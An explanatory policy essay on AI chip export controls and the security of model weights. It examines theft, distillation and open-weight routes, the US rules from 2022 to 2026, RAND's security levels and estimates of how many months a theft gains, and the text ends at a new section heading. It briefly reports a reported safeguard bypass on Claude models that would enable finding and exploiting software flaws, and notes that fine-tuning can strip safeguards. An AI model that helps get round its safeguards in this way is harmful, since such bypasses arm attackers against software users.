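# Chip export controls and the security of AI model weights: does each policy need the other?

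## What chip controls and weight security restrict

Chip export controls require a licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to certain countries and companies. The United States has used them since October 2022, chiefly against China. Weight security consists of the technical, physical and personnel measures an AI developer uses to stop outsiders or its own staff from copying a finished model. Both policies are meant partly to keep rivals from matching frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Where they cannot prevent this, they may still lengthen the lag, which is the number of months between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it.

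Analysts disagree about whether either policy is worth much alone. Some argue that chip controls are wasted if China can steal the finished model. Others argue that guarding models is wasted if Chinese developers can soon train equally capable ones. Economists call two policies complements if each does more when the other is in place, and substitutes if each does less. Whether chip controls and weight security are complements or substitutes depends first on what each physically prevents.

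### From chips to a file

A language model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and an architecture, the fixed scheme a computer uses to combine those numbers with a user's text and produce an answer. Training finds values for the weights, starting from random ones. The computer runs text through the model in small fragments called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Inference is the use of the finished weights to produce outputs. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of AI chips.

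As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with one trillion weights, all active at every step, on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip used to train many models of 2023 and 2024, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in such a run, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months.

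Training does not make the file of weights any bigger, because each adjustment overwrites a weight's previous value. The finished file holds one number per weight, however many tokens the model was trained on. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. One with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a laptop's drive. Inference takes only about two operations per weight per token, and about fifteen of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to hold the two-terabyte model. Running a few copies takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers.

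Model weights are worth stealing because using a model costs far less than making one. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only compute for inference and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The size of the weights file helps the defender a little. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to leave a building over a one-gigabit connection, and a security team can watch for or throttle a transfer that long.

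### Five routes to a frontier capability

A foreign developer that wants a frontier model's capabilities can train its own model, steal an existing model's weights, steal the methods used to build it, imitate it using its outputs, or download a model someone else published.

Chip controls aim to restrict model development. A developer with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, and each takes longer. To limit development, the controls have to cover rented chips as well as purchased ones, because training on chips in Malaysia produces the same weights as training on chips in Shanghai. Renting chips in a data centre abroad, known as remote access, stayed largely outside the rules until late 2026.

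Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. Of the two policies, only weight security protects against this theft, though chip controls may limit how many copies of the model the thief can run.

Developers keep some of their methods unpublished. These algorithmic secrets let them get more capability from the same compute, and are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The paper identifies 44 ways of stealing it and treats compartmentalisation, or letting each employee see only the part they need, as the main defence. Securing the weights leaves most of these routes open. Chip controls still limit what a thief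 can do with a stolen method, because using it requires training a model, but the method lets the thief get more capability from each chip.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Any customer who can query the stronger model can collect its outputs without stealing its weights, so protecting the weight file does not prevent distillation. RAND nevertheless includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors and recommends, at its middle security level and above, a cap on the number of queries from one set of credentials. Distillation also requires chips to train the new model.

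The last route is to download the weights of an open-weight model, which anybody can do. A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, as do some American ones. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. American export rules have not restricted published weights either.

All five routes thus involve chips, and weight security closes one. That does not mean chip controls matter more, because the same control can affect the routes very differently. A shortage severe enough to prevent a training run of 10^26 operations may barely hinder someone who wants to run a stolen model on a few hundred chips.

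### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began requiring licences to sell China chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but nearly the same processing speed for AI work, and lawfully sold it in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed threshold and judged chips by their total processing performance and their performance relative to size, which brought the H800 under the controls. A companion rule added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended the equipment licence requirements beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis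 & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Under the 2023 revision, exporters also needed a licence from November 2023 to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary in a third country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* records that BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, because a later rule had moved it to a different provision and BIS had then declined to enforce that rule.

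That later rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, is the only one in which Washington has covered both chips and weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eighteen close allies could buy chips without restriction, and orders equivalent to about 1,700 advanced chips or fewer needed no licence anywhere outside the countries of concern. Most other countries faced a cap of 50,000 chips for buyers without approved status. A government could double that cap by aligning its export controls and security rules with American ones.

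BIS added a new entry, 4E091, to its control list to cover model weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the entry did not cover models whose weights are publicly available. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a large closed model's weights to a data centre in India, for example, but could have posted the same weights publicly online without one.

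A licence requirement restrains the owner of the weights but not a thief, who will not apply for a licence. The framework therefore paired the requirement with security standards for places that stored advanced weights or large numbers of chips. The baseline security duties for approved data centres would have begun on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The weight control would also have required a Chinese company that trained a large closed model on rented American chips abroad to get a licence before bringing the weights home. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, urged the government to keep the weight provisions for this reason, as an effective control on remote access.

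Compliance with the framework was to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

The next change loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales there of Nvidia's H200, which was a generation behind the company's best chip but more powerful than any it had been free to sell in China since 2023. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026 and moved applications for chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says that the total processing performance of the exported chips may not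 exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, and that applicants must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep military and intelligence users from renting the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

For four years, Chinese developers could often rent chips that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, which is the federal government's term under a recent executive order.) Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies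 with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses to compare chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. On the assumptions of the earlier example, that many chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, which leaves some room for a customer to stay under it by spreading rentals over unconnected sites. Many small rentals would be adequate for inference and modest experiments,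 but much less suitable for one large training run, in which the chips must exchange data constantly.

The rule also applies to data centres that were already renting out more than the threshold to Chinese companies. They have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on their future supply. A separate provision requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files the necessary reports.

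In the same document, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Framework and, as Morrison Foerster notes, entry 4E091 with it. The two steps are more consistent than they may seem, because regulators had already lost, in practice, the indirect check on rented training that CNAS wanted to preserve, and they now have a direct one. But the direct check applies only to chips, and since 19 November the American control list has had no entry for AI model weights.

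### The licence requirement for Mythos and Fable

Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had placed controls on one company that went further than the Diffusion Framework and lasted eighteen days. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The reported cause was a method of bypassing the models' safeguards that would have let users find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them. Anthropic could not separate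 foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5 but didn't change the requirement for Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

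The letter restricted the use of a model, whereas the Diffusion Framework had restricted only the transfer of its weights. Requiring a licence for access would cover distillation, which neither chip controls nor weight security can stop. The letter's legal basis was doubtful, however. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. BIS had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code or the underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown takes a pending bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, as a further sign that BIS lacked the power it had just used.

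Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's best possible argument weak. That argument is that access to a model amounts to a release of the model itself, because the model could be distilled. The same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. Giving a foreign national a copy of the weights, however, probably does count as a release of technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside.

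The government has since relied on voluntary arrangements for new models. In August 2026 officials showed developers a framework for federal review of frontier models before release. The framework exempted open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering including them.

### What developers must do to protect weights

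Federal export law can forbid a company to hand over its weights in a particular case, but it sets no general standard for guarding them. California and New York have passed laws that address weight security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so they might not have to report successful espionage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law specifies how strong the protection must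 be.

Most of the debate about weight security uses a scale from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale defines each security level by the attacker that a system can probably withstand, and lists measures for each level, including all those from the levels below.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Some of the measures |
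|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
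| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use; eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers. The wording is more cautious for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that a company would need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had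 made the theft a priority.

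## The argument that stolen weights would undo chip controls

Chip controls make it harder to train a frontier model, but someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the strongest conclusion from this in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the United States would put money, industry and talent into AI, but that "none of that matters if China or others can simply steal the model weights". He was thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, which he thought developers might build by 2027.

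Lennart Heim, a supporter of chip controls who was then leading compute research at RAND, came to a similar view. In an interview with ChinaTalk around the end of 2024, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he described how easily secrets escaped from American developers and said that "this IP leakage completely undermines American export controls".

According to this argument, chip controls leave a Chinese developer with fewer or slower chips, so it has to settle for a weaker model or take longer to reach the same quality. Someone who copies the weights gets the trained model without doing the training run, so the controls no longer limit how good a model the thief can use. They have delayed the thief's access to that model only by the time between the end of training and the theft, which could be a few days.

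Neither writer concludes that the United States should drop the controls. Aschenbrenner called them prescient. Heim expected them to become a tighter constraint as training runs grew towards millions of chips, and he wanted better security so that the controls would keep working. He made his remark about leakage just after describing people picking up unpublished methods at parties in San Francisco.

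### How long a stolen model stays useful

A single theft would offset chip controls only temporarily, because the stolen model does not improve while American developers keep training better ones. Suppose that chip controls keep Chinese developers 12 months behind, and that a spy copies the best American model on the day its training ends. The lag falls to zero, then grows by a month each month until, after 12 months, Chinese developers have trained an equal model themselves. Over that year the lag averages six months instead of 12, and then the theft has no further effect. A theft every six months would hold the average at three months. Permanently cancelling the effect of the controls would require lasting access to a developer's systems or repeated thefts.

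This objection is weaker when the thief takes a model that hasn't been released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published soon after DeepSeek became famous, argues that developers' internal models are the most valuable targets. Stealing one could give the thief a better model than any on sale. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave a newer example in his testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Anthropic had given only selected partners access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. A thief who wants to break into foreign networks may also get most of the benefit within months, before the model is much out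 of date.

A stolen model's ageing matters even less if the model can do AI research, the case Aschenbrenner feared most. A country that stole such a model could use it to develop a successor, and might then keep pace even if it had been far behind. In the example above, the lag would stay near zero after a single theft instead of growing again. The thief would need many chips to run the automated researchers and their experiments, so chip controls would still slow the work.

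Some people told Aschenbrenner that the United States would stay ahead even if its models leaked. He replied that the size of the lead also matters. American developers could spend an extra six months on safety at a critical point if they led by one or two years, but not if they led by one or two months. He also argued that China might build data centres faster and take fewer precautions. This is hard to reconcile with the case for chip controls, because if China could obtain more compute than the United States, the controls would have failed before any theft.

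### Whether know-how travels with the file

In 2024 Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the recipe behind it. A thief with the weights can run the model and train it further for particular tasks. Building the next model also requires information that the weights file does not list: the training data, the order of the training stages, the experiments that failed and the techniques that keep thousands of chips working together.

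Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, raised the same issue in the ChinaTalk interview when he asked whether AI methods are like recipes that anyone can copy or depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. Heim compared AI methods to the machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the most advanced chips. People have stolen ASML's intellectual property, but designs are not enough, because new technicians learn to run the machines from experienced ones. Heim suspected that tacit knowledge protects AI less, because the field is so young.

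Changes since then have probably weakened the protection further. Lohn points out that companies now record how their staff work so that AI agents can use the records, which turns knowledge in engineers' heads into files. Some of that knowledge may even end up in the weights. Banerjee observes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if a developer trains a model on its internal documents, a thief could extract its methods from the model.

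How much a thief can learn from a stolen model also depends on the thief's own skill. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and warned against basing policy on the assumption that their progress comes only from theft. A team that already trains models close to the frontier has most of the tacit knowledge it needs to learn from a stolen one. A lack of know-how would therefore hamper China much less than it would hamper a country with no serious AI developers.

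### Algorithmic secrets as compute multipliers

A thief can also steal methods instead of weights. Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers". Suppose an American developer has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and a new method cuts the compute needed for any result to a fifth. If only the Chinese developer uses the method, its tenfold deficit shrinks to twofold. If both use it, the deficit stays tenfold. The table shows each side's effective compute, which is its number of chips multiplied by the gain from the method.

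| Who uses the method | American effective compute | Chinese effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 1 | Tenfold |
| Chinese developer only | 10 | 5 | Twofold |
| American developer only | 50 | 1 | Fiftyfold |
| Both | 50 | 5 | Tenfold |

When a Chinese developer steals a method that an American developer already uses, the gap falls from fiftyfold to tenfold, because the American developer loses the advantage of secrecy but keeps its advantage in chips. Heim and Ashley Lin argued more generally in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that more efficient methods let followers recreate existing capabilities with less compute, but also let leaders build better models with the compute they have.

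The twofold figure applies when the worry is a fixed capability, such as expert skill in designing pathogens. If a model with that skill used to take ten units of compute, the stolen method cuts that to two, and the Chinese developer has one. Lin and Heim estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If the Chinese developer shares in that progress but gets no more chips, it would close a tenfold gap in about 27 months and a twofold gap in eight. The theft would therefore bring the capability forward by roughly a year and a half. That is a serious loss, but Heim's "completely undermines" is too strong for a single stolen method of this size.

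Aschenbrenner expected the total value of the secrets to be much larger. He estimated that methods were improving about threefold a year and that American developers could get years ahead if they stopped leaking them. At that rate, two years of unshared progress would be worth about ten times as much compute, and four years about a hundred times, which matches the range he gave. He thought chip controls raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold. This was a rough guess, and the gap in chips may now be wider. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter controls, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its rules. Part of that gap would come from heavier American spending, so the estimate is not directly comparable to Aschenbrenner's threefold figure. But if it is about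 right, chips and secrets could matter about equally.

Aschenbrenner wanted developers to protect their methods years before they protected their weights to the same standard. He reasoned that weights lose value when a better model replaces them, while a method can serve every later training run, including the one that produces AGI. He also thought methods were about to matter more, because the leading developers had stopped publishing their advances and he expected them to run out of useful text to train on. More chips would not get a developer past this "data wall" without new techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. In mid-2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

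Reinforcement learning did become central, but rivals caught up quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that used it to reason at length, in September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published an account of its training. If a rival can work out a major method within months, guarding it from spies delays the rival by only months. Heim had expected reasoning methods to be relatively easy to improve on because the area was new, and thought discoveries in the older parts of training were becoming harder to make. Secrets about those older parts may therefore last longer.

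Finding new methods also takes compute. Anthropic argues that developers with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements, which makes methods "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Heim gave the same account of how discovery works. This account implies that tighter chip controls make American secrets more valuable to Chinese developers, because a developer with too few chips to find a method itself has more to gain from stealing it.

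Algorithmic secrets may be harder to keep than Aschenbrenner hoped. He thought that only a few dozen people at a developer need the details of any one breakthrough, and pointed to trading firms that protect secrets a person could pass on in an hour's conversation. But Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people change companies all the time and bring secrets with them, and that preventing researchers from knowing about one another's work may slow progress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose a race to build advanced AI, but write that keeping an American lead would mean securing compute, weights and algorithmic secrets together, and that security is probably more neglected for the secrets than for the weights.

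### From a stolen model to an open one

A stolen model could also become public, most simply if someone posted the file online. Anyone could then download it, including developers who lack the chips to train anything comparable, and nobody could withdraw it. An intelligence service would have good reasons not to post the file, since doing so would reveal the theft and give every other country the model. An employee who believes that everyone should have access to AI would have fewer reasons to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) counts such people among the main threats that developers should guard against.

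A less visible way to use stolen weights is distillation, which means training a new model on the stolen model's outputs. The developer would avoid the fees, account limits and monitoring that paying customers face. Someone who holds the weights can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and training on those probabilities teaches the new model more than training on the text alone. The new model has its own weights and can have its own architecture, so its developer could publish it without posting the stolen file. The Cipher Brief calls this "take and transfer" and argues that it would let Chinese developers bypass the chip controls. DeepSeek has shown the transfer step with its own model by distilling R1's reasoning ability into smaller models.

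A thief who trains a new model on a stolen model's outputs still needs chips to generate those outputs and train the new model, so the theft would not fully bypass chip controls. But this method, called distillation, takes much less compute than training from scratch, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. A stolen model used this way also stays useful for longer, because what the new model learns from it carries over to later models.

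Whether China would release the results is uncertain. Lohn thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, while China is trying to reach the most users with free models that are good enough for many purposes. Stolen capabilities would help it improve those models and take customers from American developers. Amodei worries more about a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed. A Chinese developer might therefore use what it learned from a stolen frontier model in its closed products first and in its open ones later.

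### Which thieves security should aim to stop

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) agree that chip controls and the protection of weights belong together, but they focus on different thieves. Their plan aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments try to keep both enriched uranium and weapon designs from them. Such groups cannot train a frontier model. Chip restrictions keep them from building one and security keeps them from stealing one, so the two measures together close off most of the ways they could get a dangerous model.

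China can train models near the frontier itself, and the three authors reject the idea of making American developers secure against it. Security at that level, which they call "implausible", could take years to achieve. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all of them would send talent abroad. The authors also expect the great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and they fear that moving American research to an isolated, heavily guarded site would raise tensions.

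Hendrycks and colleagues add that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists could then use it. In their view, security that stops criminals and disgruntled employees would achieve a great deal even if Chinese intelligence could still break in. Aschenbrenner would consider that a failure, because he most wants to prevent theft by China. He proposed isolated data centres, security clearances and intensive monitoring of staff, and thought only the government could provide them.

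### Lohn's condition for government support

Lohn ended his testimony of 30 April 2026 by asking what the public gets in return for helping AI companies. He said Congress might provide energy and water, financing or guarantees for companies and data centres, and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. If China can take the resulting technology, he argued, Americans bear the burden of this help and China shares the benefits. He concluded that before supporting developers, Congress should demand assurances that they can protect their technology.

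The same logic applies to chip controls, which cost American chipmakers sales in return for a lead that a thief could shorten by stealing model weights. The proposal would also give the government leverage it now lacks. California's and New York's laws require only what Lohn calls "abstract cyber defenses", and he would prefer a more specific federal law for developers with large revenues or computing budgets. Without such a law, he suggests, the federal cybersecurity agency might be able to issue binding directives, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways.

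Lohn did not say what would count as an adequate assurance, though the proposal depends on it. RAND considered stopping a top-priority operation by a leading state out of reach in 2024, so no company could honestly promise to do it. A promise to stop criminals would be realistic but would not address theft by China, which was Lohn's subject. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article that QOSHE reposted, offers a more concrete condition. Developers would have to ensure that no single person can access or remove critical weights, and the government would require this for federal contracts and for privileges under the export rules. An auditor could check compliance fairly easily. The safeguard would stop a lone insider, but not necessarily state hackers who had taken over several employees' accounts.

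## The argument that guarding weights is pointless while rivals can train their own

A Chinese developer with enough chips can train a model equal to an American one, however well the American developer guards its weights. This challenges Lohn's proposal, which depends on the assumption that protecting American models will keep their capabilities from China. If training an equal model takes only a few months, protecting the weights delays China by only that long, and strong weight security may not be worth its cost.

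Alec Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, comes close to arguing that guarding weights is pointless while rivals can train their own. RAND had written that protecting frontier models from theft would matter more as they became more capable. Muffett, who has worked in computing since the 1980s, replied that such efforts "will become less important". His main evidence is the history of Unix, an operating system whose source code AT&T let universities see only under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions, and by about 1995 Linux, a free replacement, had made the secrecy pointless. Muffett thinks RAND's measures would suit a company's staff database but are useless for frontier weights. He advises developers to publish their work and stay ahead by innovating faster.

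The comparison with Unix leaves out chips. Programmers could write Linux on ordinary computers, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that a government can try to withhold. The restrictions on Unix also lasted about 20 years, by Muffett's own dates, before a credible replacement arrived. If a frontier model took that long to match, guarding it would be well worthwhile.

Other writers supply the missing premises, though they were discussing markets and regulation rather than theft. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, describes open models as catching up with closed ones "in only a few months". According to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, export controls "may buy time" but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain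 models that are so easy to copy. On these premises, China will get enough chips to match each American model within months and may then publish the result, so a theft only makes this happen sooner.

### How many months a theft gains

A thief has to break in, copy the file, work out how to run it and set up the chips. The time gained is therefore the lag minus the time these steps take. If Chinese developers are four months behind and the steps take two months, the theft gives China the model two months before it would have trained an equal one. If they are 12 months behind, the same theft gains ten months.

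| Lag | Gain if theft and deployment take 1 month | Gain if they take 2 months | Gain if they take 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 11 months | 10 months | 8 months |

If stealing and deploying a model takes two months, a developer that is four months behind gains two months from the theft, while one that is twelve months behind gains ten. Chip controls that hold Chinese developers back therefore make weight security more valuable, and the case against guarding weights is strongest where the controls are failing. The controls seem to have some effect. The Chinese developer MiniMax wrote in December 2026 that "persistent compute constraints" made it harder to train very large models, although it was also advertising how well it had coped with them.

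Brundage used similar reasoning in early 2025 to answer people who thought DeepSeek's cheap replication of o1 had made weights unimportant. He expected DeepSeek to train far more expensive models eventually, but thought American companies would be further ahead by then if the government kept its export controls.

Security can also help even if it only delays a theft. If stealing the weights takes four months instead of two, a rival four months behind gains nothing by it, but a rival 12 months behind still gains eight months. A developer with rivals close behind might therefore settle for measures that slow a thief down, while one with a long lead has more reason to pay for measures that prevent theft.

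Lags measured between public releases can understate what a thief gains. Suppose an American developer keeps a finished model to itself for three months, and a Chinese developer releases an equal one four months after the American release. The Chinese release then comes seven months after the American model was finished, so a thief who stole that model as soon as training ended would gain three months more than the release dates suggest. The extra gain disappears if the Chinese developer also holds its model back for three months before release.

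### When the rival publishes its weights

If a Chinese developer matches an American model but keeps its own weights private, China has the capability, while most other countries and criminal groups still do not. Guarding the American weights still keeps them from thieves who could not have trained such a model themselves. If the Chinese developer publishes its weights, guarding the American model it matched no longer achieves much against anyone.

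Publication is the most persuasive part of the argument against secrecy. A group that can neither train nor steal a frontier model might never otherwise get the weights, but once they are published it can download them the same day as everyone else. American weight security cannot delay publication by Chinese developers, unless they would have used a stolen model to publish sooner.

Many of these groups could already have used a closed model through an ordinary account, but its developer can watch for misuse and cut them off. Nobody can do that to someone who runs a downloaded copy. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

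Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable ones may need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Smaller models spread more easily. In August 2026 Alibaba published a model with 27 billion weights that runs on a consumer computer, alongside a flagship with 2.4 trillion. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

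### What a few months are worth

Two months would matter little for most uses of AI but could matter a great deal for a model that finds unknown flaws in software. Defenders who have the model first can fix flaws before attackers learn of them. With a four-month lag, they have four months to do this if the weights are secure, but only two if a thief takes the weights. An intelligence service could also use the flaws to enter foreign networks and keep its access after the owners fixed the flaws.

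This head start may not last long. MiniMax says that in tests, its new M4 model found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and combined flaws to attack the company's own systems (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the state-run Global Times).

Repeated thefts would gain more than a single theft. Someone who stole every new model would stay two months behind the frontier for as long as the thefts continued, which would cut a four-month lag in half and a 12-month lag by five-sixths.

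Brundage adds that some weights, such as those of a model trained on very sensitive data, will be worth protecting even if rivals can match the best general models. A rival could not reproduce such a model without the data. He therefore wants developers and governments to build strong protection now and decide later which models need it.

Muffett's preference for speed is a better objection, because security can slow research. Suppose new safeguards delay an American model by two months, while a Chinese developer four months behind keeps to its schedule. The American lead shrinks to two months, the same lead a theft would have left. If the lead starts at 12 months, the same delay leaves ten months, compared with two after a theft. Security that slows research is much easier to justify when chip controls or other advantages keep the lead long.

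### Average scores and dangerous skills

Rivals can be close behind on average but further behind in the skills that matter most for security. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 55 on a broad index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Webster notes that American and British government testers had earlier rated leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber skills.

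Some of this gap is deliberate. Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Alibaba removed data meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training but kept data for finding and fixing flaws, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. If Chinese models were four months behind on average but 12 months behind in hacking, a thief who wanted a hacking tool would gain ten months instead of two.

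However, published models don't reliably show what capabilities the Chinese government could obtain. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. A company that can filter out hacking data could also choose to include it. The gap may therefore be much smaller for Chinese intelligence than for criminals who rely on downloaded models.

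Averages can also understate the danger a model poses. DeepSeek's new risk policy, published on 3 December, rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because a model that trails overall might still be among the most dangerous in one area (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

### Chinese developers' partial turn to closed models

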